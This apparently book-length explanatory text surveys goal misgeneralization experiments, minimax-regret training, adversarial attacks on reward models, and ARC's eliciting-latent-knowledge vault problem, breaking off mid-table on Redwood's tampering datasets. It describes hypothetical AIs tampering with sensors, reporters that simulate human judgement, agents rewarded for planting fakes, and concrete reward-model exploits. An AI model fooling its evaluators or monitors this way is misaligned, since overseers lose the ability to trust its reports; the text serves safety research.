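Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

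"Get to the end of the level" is a *proxy goal*, a goal that earns nearly as much reward in training as the intended one but diverges from it elsewhere. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations.

The 100,000 generated training levels had different layouts, but the coin was always in the same place. When the coin was placed randomly in 2 per cent of the levels, the agent missed it much less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further. The agent sometimes reached the coin by accident because it lay on the way to the end of the level, so the researchers measured how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Even the agent trained without randomly placed coins touched visible coins slightly more often than that, so it had not learned to ignore coins completely.

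An agent that misses the coin might be incompetent in the new levels rather than pursuing the wrong goal. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues compare the probability that the agent's path came from pursuing some goal with the probability that it came from responding mechanically to whatever was in front of it. They tested this method on a small grid with paths they had constructed themselves. The goal explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

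In one maze game, researchers trained an agent, shown as a mouse, to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but until the region was quite large, they still relied on the cheese's usual location, even though it was no longer a reliable guide.

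In another maze, the agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The designers might have intended either the shape or the colour as the goal, and no training level had separated the two.

In a third game, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Keys were scarce in training, so they were worth looking for, and the agent came across them more often than it earned reward.

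### Two wrong goals in one agent

These agents have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward will follow. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that earn more reward than the critic predicted.

Langosco and colleagues found that, across 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor ran through the wall and kept going in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

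Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right one, so correcting an agent's estimate of what is valuable may not change the goal it pursues.

### Levels that separate a goal from its proxy

The coin experiments do not show how many unusual levels are enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this question mathematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They write $\theta$ for a level (one complete layout of the game) and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the average return a policy $\pi$ earns in that level under the reward function $R$. $R$ rewards the intended goal, $\tilde{R}$ rewards a proxy goal, and all returns lie between 0 and 1.

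In a *non-distinguishing level*, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{R}$ is also optimal for $R$. In a *distinguishing level*, pursuing the proxy goal can earn less reward than pursuing the intended goal. A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for $\tilde{R}$ falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under $R$. The definition requires only one such policy because a proxy goal may not determine everything the agent does. For example, a mouse that wants only to reach the corner might then eat the cheese or stay where it is. In the vault, a night with a recognizably frozen camera is a distinguishing level for the goal of having the camera show a diamond.

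Ordinary training aims for *maximum expected value*, the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels. Domain randomization has this aim too. Because real training stops before it reaches the exact optimum, Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best as a possible result. They write $\alpha$ for the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ for their share in deployment. Their Theorem 1 then states that if

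$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

some policy meets the training standard, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there.

The proof constructs such a policy by having it pursue the proxy goal in every level. The policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the whole return, in each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

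Suppose 1 training level in 200 is distinguishing, a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and training stops when the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. A policy that fails every distinguishing level and no others has an average return of 0.995. This is only 0.005 below the best possible return of 1, so training can stop there. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the policy's return there is 0.

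Adding distinguishing levels helps only in proportion to how common they become. If 1 level in 50 is distinguishing, a policy that fails all of them loses 0.02 and no longer passes, but a policy that fails half of them still passes. Theorem 1 also shows only that a wrong goal can survive, not that it will. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model which goals a network learns most easily.

### Training against the worst levels

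The alternative objective uses *regret*, the gap between the return a policy gets in a level and the best return possible there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

In training for *minimax expected regret*, an adversary chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$ on which the policy's average regret is highest, and the policy has to make that regret as low as possible:

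$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The adversary is a procedure for selecting levels. In the example, the policy has a regret of 1 in the distinguishing levels and 0 in all others, so the adversary selects only the distinguishing levels. Those levels were rare in the original mix, which kept the policy's average regret at 0.005. When the adversary selects the levels, the average rises to 1, a hundred times the tolerance.

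Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in deployment, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A policy that sees the whole level could act optimally in each one, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment.

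Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every mix of levels must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only gradually. If it always finds levels within 0.02 of the highest regret, and the policy comes within 0.01 of the lowest regret against that adversary, the policy is within 0.03 of the minimax regret.

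Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler rule, in which the adversary chooses the levels with the lowest return. About 80 per cent of the levels it stored were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary random mazes. The mouse can earn nothing in these mazes, so it learns nothing from them. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because no policy has any regret in an impossible level.

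### How the algorithms choose levels

No practical adversary can examine every level, and the best possible return in a level is usually unknown. The algorithms differ in where they get new levels and how they estimate regret.

Dennis and colleagues proposed regret-based training in 2020, with an algorithm called PAIRED. One network builds levels, and two agents play them. The algorithm estimates the first agent's regret by subtracting its return from the second agent's return. The level builder receives this difference as its reward, so it gains nothing from building an impossible level, because both agents fail.

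*Prioritized level replay* draws levels at random from the original mix, rather than building them, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version with a store of 4,096 levels and two kinds of round. In the first, the policy plays a batch of new levels without training on them, and the algorithm stores those where the policy's estimated regret is high. In the second, the policy trains on stored levels, and the algorithm updates their regret estimates. They ran about two rounds of the first kind for every round of the second.

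ACCEL adds a third step. After each training round, it randomly changes the levels the policy has just played, for example by adding or removing a wall, and stores the altered levels that have high estimated regret. One useful level can produce many similar ones this way.

All three methods in the study, including domain randomization, updated the policy with PPO and differed only in how they chose levels. PPO is a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic predicted, and limits how far the policy can change in each update.

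Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret in two ways. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in the level minus its current average return. The exact version replaces the highest achieved return with the true maximum, which a program computes from the map. In a maze where the cheese is $d$ steps away, the maximum is $0.999^{d-1}$, because reward loses 0.1 per cent of its value with each step of delay.

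For example, if the cheese is 20 steps away, the maximum is 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there has a regret of 0.98, while a mouse that reaches the cheese after a detour of 10 steps has a regret of only 0.01. With the exact estimate, levels that expose the wrong goal therefore rank highest in the store. The practical estimate works only if the mouse has reached the cheese at least once, perhaps by accident. If it never has, its highest return and its current return are both 0, so the level gets an estimated regret of 0, the same as an impossible level.

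### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of Langosco and colleagues' games on a 13-by-13 grid. In "cheese in the corner", the cheese usually lies in the top left corner. In "cheese on a dish", it usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. "Keys and chests" usually has 3 keys and 10 chests, but its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the original mix from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 100 per cent. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

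| Game | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Wrong goal until about 10% of levels are distinguishing | Correct goal at 1% with every method, and at lower shares with some |
| Cheese on a dish | Correct goal from about 1% | Correct goal at some shares below 1% |
| Keys and chests | Wrong goal until about 10% | Depends strongly on the regret estimate |

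The agents with low scores were still capable. They did well in ordinary levels, and in the distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried many more keys than they needed. The thresholds also differ from CoinRun's, where a share of 2 per cent made a large difference, so no single percentage is safe for every game.

ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination, preventing goal misgeneralization in all three games at every share above zero. At the lowest of these shares, if each round draws 256 new mazes, a training run of 200 million steps can include about 1.6 million mazes, of which only about 16 would be distinguishing. Domain randomization would use each of those 16 once, while ACCEL can keep them, copy them with small changes and train on the copies.

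Each of the other combinations failed when the share was too low, and level replay with the practical regret estimate was the least reliable. In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. An agent rarely achieves a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low in the levels that mattered most. ACCEL's more flexible search then did harm, because the bad estimate led it to fill its store with copies of the wrong levels.

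With no distinguishing levels in the original mix, the methods had none to amplify, because the researchers had kept ACCEL from turning ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. In a further experiment, they lifted this restriction and let ACCEL move the cheese. ACCEL then prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

Longer training was a poor substitute for choosing levels. In cheese on a dish, domain randomization corrected the goal at a share of 1 in 1,000 when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Regret-based methods take longer per step, because the algorithm also has to play levels it does not train on. A run in the two cheese games took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

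The gap between methods also depends on how prominent the proxy is in the agent's input. The agent sees each object on a separate layer of the grid, and the researchers had repeated the dish on six layers while showing the cheese on one. When they showed the dish on only one layer, every method was fairly reliable even at small shares. Extra layers made domain randomization much worse but hardly affected the regret-based methods. The vault's camera picture is similarly prominent, so the six-layer results are probably the better guide to that case.

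Another experiment bears on faults that developers have not foreseen. The researchers limited the distinguishing training levels to those with the cheese in a region near the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with domain randomization did badly however large that region was. Agents trained with regret-based methods learned in some cases to find the cheese throughout the maze. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, some of the regret-trained agents failed at particular positions for no obvious reason.

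### What the guarantee takes for granted

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that Theorem 2 depends on two assumptions: developers can train in distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and the reward is correct in those levels.

A simulator, or a learned model that generates environments, can make the first assumption plausible for many tasks. But the theorem covers only the levels the simulator can produce. If the simulator cannot put a photograph over the vault's camera, no search will find a level that has one. When no distinguishing level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as an agent that recognizes an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert what to do.

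The experiments included no case in which the reward was wrong, but the algorithms by definition compute regret from the reward the program records. If the camera supplied the reward on frozen nights, an agent that pursues only the picture would therefore have no recorded regret on those nights. The adversary would then drop them from training, even though they are the levels that ought to correct the agent.

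If the reward is wrong, the adversary's search can also train an honest agent to cheat. Suppose that in 1 vault in 200, thieves always get in, a glass copy of the diamond is within the agent's reach, and the person who makes the morning check cannot tell glass from diamond. An honest agent earns 0 there, and an agent that plants the copy earns 1. In ordinary training with a tolerance of 0.01, the honest agent loses only 0.005 on average and passes. Under minimax regret, its recorded regret in those vaults is 1, so the adversary chooses only those vaults until the agent learns to plant the copy. Theorem 2 still holds, but it now guarantees close to the maximum *recorded* reward.

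Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax regret to become more effective as AI systems improve, because a more capable adversary will find rare distinguishing levels more easily. But it will also find errors in the reward more easily, which complicates this argument for the method. The researchers suggest that future methods might treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behaviour despite the uncertainty.

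The guarantee is also weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose a thief may come through the front or the back door, and the agent can guard only one and cannot observe which the thief will use. Its best policy is to choose at random, which has a regret of 0.5. The adversary can always choose these two levels, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.5. A policy that leaves the diamond unguarded on half of the recognizably frozen nights has the same regret on those nights, so it still counts as optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for such cases, which allows an extra shortfall equal to the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst levels and that in deployment, here 0.5. They note that a refined objective can address this by continuing to reduce regret in the other levels.

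### Searching for answers that fool a reward model

The same kind of search is harder with language models, because no program can compute the correct reward. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is the measurement, and the quality of the answer is the outcome. A bad answer that scores highly corresponds to a distinguishing level.

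Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate language model to write such answers. Their method, Adv-RM, needs two reward models: the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the attacking model earns

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{if} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. If the target's score is below this threshold, the attacker earns less than it could with any answer above it. The factor $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1, so the attacker gains more from lowering the second score than from raising the first. In a test with a simulated judge, weighting the two scores equally reduced the attack's success rate from 93 to 16 per cent. Like PAIRED, the method uses the difference between two learned systems to estimate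 something it cannot measure directly.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had people judge 50 pairs of answers per method. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored one answer higher and the judges preferred the other. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors of up to about 6 points. The attacks listed include replacing words with synonyms and training a language model on the reward model's score for too long.

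| Reward model | Adv-RM | Synonyms | Training for too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 13 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 18 | 18 |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70B model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model rewarded answers without punctuation. Llama 405B, used as a judge, identified only 24 per cent of the attacks on the 70B model as errors, far fewer than people did. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the same answers can fool both reward models and language models used as judges.

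They then used the search to repair reward models. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an attacking one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. The reward model's score on a standard benchmark barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0, so the gain was mainly in resistance to exploitation. The method took about three times as much computation.

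The labels in those pairs are guesses, because nobody checked that each attacking answer was worse. In the tests on the 340B model, the judges did not confirm the attack in about a fifth of cases, so some labels are probably wrong, although the results suggest that enough were right. The search also misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly. The attacking answers were not very diverse, and adding more than about 1,000 of them made the trained language models worse, perhaps because the reward model learned the peculiarities of the attacks.

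Other searches do not need a second reward model. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards texts that the reward model misjudges. Adding these texts to the training data, at about 5 per cent of the total, made the reward model more robust with little loss of usefulness. The paper does not claim universal robustness, because generating every possible failure could be intractable.

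*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for general patterns in a reward model's preferences instead of individual bad answers. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, it identified six patterns that a language model might exploit, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Retraining on data aimed at these patterns improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability. Because a person can recognize and check a pattern such as needless elaboration, designers have a way to supply the correct answer, which a disagreement between two reward models does not give them.

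## Proposals to add, hide or randomize sensors in a guarded vault

A game program stores the coin's position, so it can compute the correct reward in any level. In the original vault thought experiment, which Christiano and colleagues published at ARC in December 2021, people lack the information to do this. An AI runs the vault with plans too complicated for people to follow, and they can judge the results only from sensors.

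The AI has two parts. A *predictor* takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. A *planner* runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly. A plan that stops the thief and a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens can lead to the same video, so the planner has no basis for choosing the plan that stops the thief.

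Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must still register the difference somewhere, because it can't predict what a camera will show after tampering without accounting for the tampering. They therefore add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training the reporter to answer truthfully even when people can't see the answer themselves. With a truthful reporter, the designers could reject any plan that would lose the diamond.

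People supply the training answers, but only for episodes they fully understand. In these episodes a weak AI runs the vault, and if it tampers with the camera, it does so obviously. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

- The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has worked out about the vault into an answer.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

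The direct translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly, so training doesn't favour the direct translator. If people make even a few mistakes in their answers, training favours the human simulator, which copies those mistakes. When a stronger AI later finds a plan that fools people, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

The person in the earlier vault example felt for the diamond with her hand, so her answer did not depend on the camera. Here people judge from the sensors. Changing the sensors helps only if it reveals tampering that people would otherwise have missed, and if the human simulator then gets some training answers wrong.

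Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they do not want to depend on them. A capable enough planner might defeat every sensor, and they consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. They look for methods that work in the worst case, with one researcher proposing a method and another trying to describe a possible situation in which it fails.

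### Hidden sensors

One of John Maxwell's proposals in response to the report was to put a second sensor on a closed circuit so that it does not appear in the AI's model of the vault. The planner would gain nothing by fooling a sensor missing from its model, so a disagreement between the hidden sensor and the main camera would reveal tampering.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano considers a version in which people also see the hidden sensor's readings before answering the training questions. Suppose they label 1,000 episodes, and in 100 of them a thief fools the main camera but not the hidden sensor. The table compares three rules the reporter might learn.

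| What the reporter's answer tracks | Correct training answers | Answer after a theft that fools both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| What a person would conclude from the main camera | 900 | The diamond is there |
| What a person would conclude from both sensors | 1,000 | The diamond is there |
| Whether the diamond is there | 1,000 | The diamond is gone |

The hidden sensor rules out a simulator of a person who sees only the main camera, but not a simulator of a person who sees both sensors. Christiano argues that simulating this better-informed person may take little extra computation. The AI might notice the hidden sensor or guess where it is from what the designers have done before. If it is unsure, it can predict what such a sensor would probably show.

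Maxwell replied that designers control the data. If the AI learns only from records made before the sensor was installed, and those records leave out what the designers did in the past, the AI is unlikely to plan around that particular sensor. This reply is good for the planner but weaker for the reporter, because in Christiano's version people's answers depend on the hidden sensor, so the reporter's training data contain evidence of it.

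A planner can also fool a hidden sensor by accident. If it knows about only one camera, it might replace the diamond with a glass copy, which would fool every other camera too. A hidden scale under the pedestal would be harder to fool this way, because glass is lighter than diamond. A hidden sensor is therefore most useful if it measures something that the known sensors do not.

A hidden sensor also becomes less useful the more a team uses it. Suppose that 1 in 10 of the systems a team might build guards the diamond, 1 in 20 fools both sensors, and the hidden sensor exposes the rest. A third of the systems that pass will be ones that fool both sensors, however many the team discards first. If the team keeps adjusting its design until a system passes, that share may be higher. Maxwell acknowledged this problem and compared it to machine-learning researchers spoiling a test set by consulting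 it too often.

### Feeding the model a fixed recording

Maxwell also proposed a way to remove the incentive to fool the second sensor. It starts with a model $F_2(A, S_1, S_2)$ that uses the actions $A$, the main camera's readings $S_1$ and the second sensor's readings $S_2$ to predict whether the diamond is safe. The designers build training episodes in which the second sensor correctly contradicts what the actions and the camera suggest. The model can answer these correctly only by relying on the second sensor.

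The designers then replace the second sensor's input with a fixed recording $\bar{S}_2$ in which nothing happens, and score plans with

$$F_1(A, S_1) = F_2(A, S_1, \bar{S}_2)$$

No plan can change the recording, so fooling the real second sensor doesn't raise a plan's score. Maxwell called the idea half-baked and acknowledged that it might have unintended consequences.

The fixed recording does remove that incentive, but it leaves the planner with a poor score. If the model relies entirely on the second sensor, the recording makes it rate every plan as safe, including one that lets a thief carry the diamond past the main camera. If the model still gives the camera some weight, for instance on events the second sensor does not cover, the planner can still raise its score by fooling the camera. In that case, the real second sensor could serve as an independent check on the finished plan, with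 the same limits as any other hidden sensor.

### Sensors that do not exist

Designers could also randomize the sensors. In Maxwell's version, they repeatedly place a camera at random and train a model to predict its readings from the actions, the other data and six numbers that give the camera's position and direction. They can then use the model to predict what a camera anywhere in the vault would show. A seventh input could select a camera, a microphone or a touch sensor. A description in words could specify a sensor that nobody knows how to build.

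Another AI could then search for the imaginary sensor most likely to change a person's verdict. For example, touch sensors in the floor might show that a visitor left heavier by exactly the weight of the diamond.

Randomizing the camera's position helped Tobin and colleagues' object detector work on real images, but the designers of the vault want predictions for cameras that are not there. Christiano objects that every training example comes from a sensor that somebody actually installed. If the model can distinguish installed sensors from missing ones, a description of a missing sensor is unlike anything in its training, so training does not determine how it will answer. It might infer that something odd has happened to the dataset and predict nonsense.

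Even a perfect prediction might not help. Suppose the AI searches the vault for sensors and tampers with each one it finds. If the imaginary camera had been there, the AI would have tampered with it too, so a correct prediction of what it would show is a false picture of the vault. Christiano also imagines tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with copies good enough to pass almost any experiment. Another recipient of an ARC prize doubted this example, because a small enough sensor should detect the machines before they finish their work. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to an AI that tampers with each sensor it finds.

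### Splicing the training data

Maxwell's main reply was that a model learns whatever fits its training data, which designers can edit. A model can predict a sensor's readings without treating the sensor as real, just as a person can work out what light would pass through an imaginary pinhole.

To teach a model to predict what a missing microphone would have recorded, the designers first film the empty vault with a rotating camera. They then mount a microphone on the wall, repeat the camera movement, and record the sound. They train the model to predict the second session's sound from the first session's film. The model makes larger errors if it predicts silence or static because the film shows no microphone.

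A similar edit deals with tampering:

1. A robot arm damages a microphone so that it no longer picks up footsteps.
2. The designers replace it with an identical working microphone, and somebody walks past.
3. They join the two sound recordings and insert a signal that marks the period of tampering.
4. They cut the replacement out of the film, so that it appears to show only one microphone.

The edited recording contains footsteps after the damage, so a model that predicts silence from a damaged microphone is wrong, and one that predicts a working microphone with a warning signal is right. Maxwell suggested similar edits for imaginary sensors. For example, the designers would film somebody placing the nine of hearts face down on a deck, then write the reading that an X-ray sensor would have given.

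These edits would rule out a model that only predicts the damaged sensor's output. They also provide trusted labels, because the designers know that somebody walked past and which card is on top. But a model that predicts what the designers would have put in the recording could fit the edited data as well as one that predicts what actually happened. If the AI tampers in a way that the designers would not recognize, they would not have edited the recording, so the model that predicts their edits would predict the false reading and give no warning.

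Maxwell saw that a model might learn to recognize edited data. He suggested training a classifier to tell edited episodes from ordinary ones, then improving the edits until the classifier could no longer do so. Designers could also alter the live data so that it looked edited. Both measures make it harder for the model to behave differently on edited and live data, but neither provides a correct answer when nobody understands the tampering.

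He also suggested removing all knowledge of a real type of sensor from a model, then asking it to predict that sensor's readings from a description in words. The model would practice on a sensor it knew only from the description, and the real sensor would supply the correct readings. But a capable AI might still infer that such sensors exist, because it is hard to teach a model a lot about human civilization without letting it work out that people can build microphones.

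### Experiments and interrupted plans

People could investigate after the AI has acted, rather than installing more sensors in advance. A second AI might tell them how to build an X-ray machine that would show whether the pedestal was empty.

The Alignment Research Center describes two ways such an experiment could fail. The AI might have tampered with every instrument that would record the result, or with the equipment used to run the experiment. The experiment might also involve tampering itself. If a second AI can stage convincing evidence of a theft in any vault, that evidence does not show that a theft took place.

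One response is to count the steps needed to produce evidence of a problem, assuming that exposing an existing fake takes fewer steps than staging a new one. Christiano's counterexample is an AI that can use $10N + 100$ steps to tamper in a way that takes $N$ steps to undo. A simple fake takes 200 steps to stage and 10 to undo, so the test works. But if the AI uses 3,100 steps, people need 300 to undo the tampering, more than the 200 needed to stage a simple fake. The vault with the most tampering would then be rated less suspicious than an honest one.

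Another proposal compares hidden tampering with tampering that people can see. An AI that plans to show a false picture must specify the picture somehow, and a slightly different plan might show an impossible scene, which people could recognize as tampering. The two plans may also begin with the same steps, so people could interrupt the AI halfway and find the evidence.

Christiano replies that a plan may have no such near neighbours. As an extreme case, he imagines an AI that first computes a short code from its next 50,000 actions, then installs a device that cuts its power if its actions do not match the code. If anyone changes a single action, the AI shuts down instead of tampering visibly. A less artificial plan may depend on many small preparations, so that changing the final result requires different actions from the start.

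### How much the counterexamples prove

Christiano claims only that these failures are possible. He writes that it would also be interesting to find the most probable failures and estimate how likely they are, but he does not attempt it. A company that wants a safer vault this year could reasonably install a hidden scale, even though an imaginable AI could defeat it. The counterexamples matter more to someone who wants a guarantee that holds however capable the AI becomes.

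Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They compare an honest agent with an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator is always right in training but makes mistakes in some other conditions, a training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training may produce the evaluation simulator. If an agent can learn to predict mistakes that the evaluator makes in training, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

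In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's readings, and the station's wind gauge jams at "no wind". If the evaluator checks the answers against a different station, a capable agent stops repeating the jammed reading and estimates the wind from other evidence. The second station serves the same purpose as the hand check in the vault. But it helps only where somebody can obtain its readings, and the theorem still applies if the evaluator makes mistakes under even one condition outside training.

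The theorem does not establish how often training would go wrong. Real training methods tend to produce some solutions, such as simpler ones, over others that are equally successful, and this tendency could favour honesty or work against it. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. ARC expects an AI to use concepts that are hard to translate into human ones, which would make the direct translator more complicated and perhaps less likely to emerge.

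### The prizes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave $2,000 to Maxwell, $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit for their proposals, then opened a contest. The rules, published in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, required new entries to work even if the AI could tamper without any suspicious sign, no later experiment could reveal the tampering, and it did not resemble any visible kind. These conditions left little room for proposals that only changed the sensors. ARC also suspected that better data alone could not solve the problem, and that training would probably have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

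The contest drew 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. It had offered up to $50,000 for an especially promising idea. Some entries were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

Two groups of entries resemble methods from robotics. In the first, entrants proposed training the reporter in realistic simulations, where the code records whether the diamond is there. ARC doubted that anyone could build simulations broad and realistic enough, and feared that a reporter could be honest about simulated vaults but still predict people's judgements about real ones. The robot hand's success gives some reason for optimism about moving from simulation to reality, but its designers knew what they had to simulate, whereas the vault's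 designers would have to simulate tampering they do not understand.

Other entrants proposed randomly removing parts of the input, much like sensor dropout, so that a human simulator could not tell which clues people had seen. ARC answered that the simulator could still make its best guess about what a person would say. Random gaps make the simulation less accurate, but they do not reward the reporter for knowing more than the person who wrote the training answers.

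### From sensors to the predictor's internal workings

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, proposes detecting tampering by examining the predictor's internal calculations. The aim is to distinguish predictions that the diamond will really stay in the vault from predictions that someone will tamper with the cameras. In ordinary training episodes, the predicted pictures make sense because they reflect a real room, whereas after tampering they make sense because somebody designed them to. If the predictor uses different calculations in the two cases, a detector could flag an episode in which the usual calculation is missing, even if nobody has labelled an example of that kind of tampering.

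There might be no efficient way to tell two different causes apart. ARC illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. To test $n$, one picks a smaller number $a$ and checks whether dividing $a^n$ by $n$ leaves the remainder $a$. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail for most choices of $a$. But a few numbers that are not prime, such as 561, pass for every choice. Someone who knew only this test could not tell them from primes, and a search for numbers that pass it and also have some rare property might find mostly non-primes.

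Primes are not a true example of causes that nobody can distinguish, because mathematicians have better tests for them. ARC knew of no true example, but it still gave only about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. There may also be nothing to detect, because if the readings will be the same whether or not the diamond is stolen, a predictor can forecast them without working out where the diamond is.

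ARC therefore kept better sensors as a fallback, and made a stronger case for them than it had in 2021. Other AI systems could help design the sensors and search for their weaknesses. People could reject any plan whose records looked even slightly suspicious, without having to prove tampering. But sensor readings are stored as data, and an AI that took control of the computers could rewrite them. ARC was also reluctant to rely on the defenders' greater physical power as the only thing keeping the most capable systems from tampering.

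*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found anomaly detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all the models and tasks it covered. The next section describes Roger and colleagues' datasets, which test detection on cases more like the vault.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer pursues most of the approaches in its 2021 report, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024). In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher explains why he became sceptical of the plan that replaced them. A current researcher, speaking only for himself, calls both accounts out of date in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. He describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model, and to use that structure to estimate how the model will behave. This plan relies on understanding the model's internal workings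 rather than on giving people more sensors.

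## Detecting tampered measurements when several sensors agree

ARC and its contestants exchanged arguments about tampering but did not measure how well anyone can detect it. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four text datasets to measure this. Each example pairs a text describing some actions with several yes-or-no measurements and a label for whether the outcome actually occurred. When every measurement is positive, the example is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not.

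Measurements always match the truth in the trusted set, so only the untrusted set contains fake positives. A detector has to identify them without any true labels from that set or any labelled examples of completely successful tampering. Roger and colleagues left such examples out on purpose, because the labels would have to come from another measurement, such as a person's judgement, and tampering might fool that too.

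### A diamond in a Python list

The first dataset turns the guarded vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with one diamond. A protector and then a robber each run some code, and three measurements follow: whether the highest shine of any item is 5, whether the highest hardness is 5, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". The true label is whether a diamond is still in the list. The detector reads the code but not the measurement results.

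One fake positive works like this:

| Step | Measurement it fools |
|---|---|
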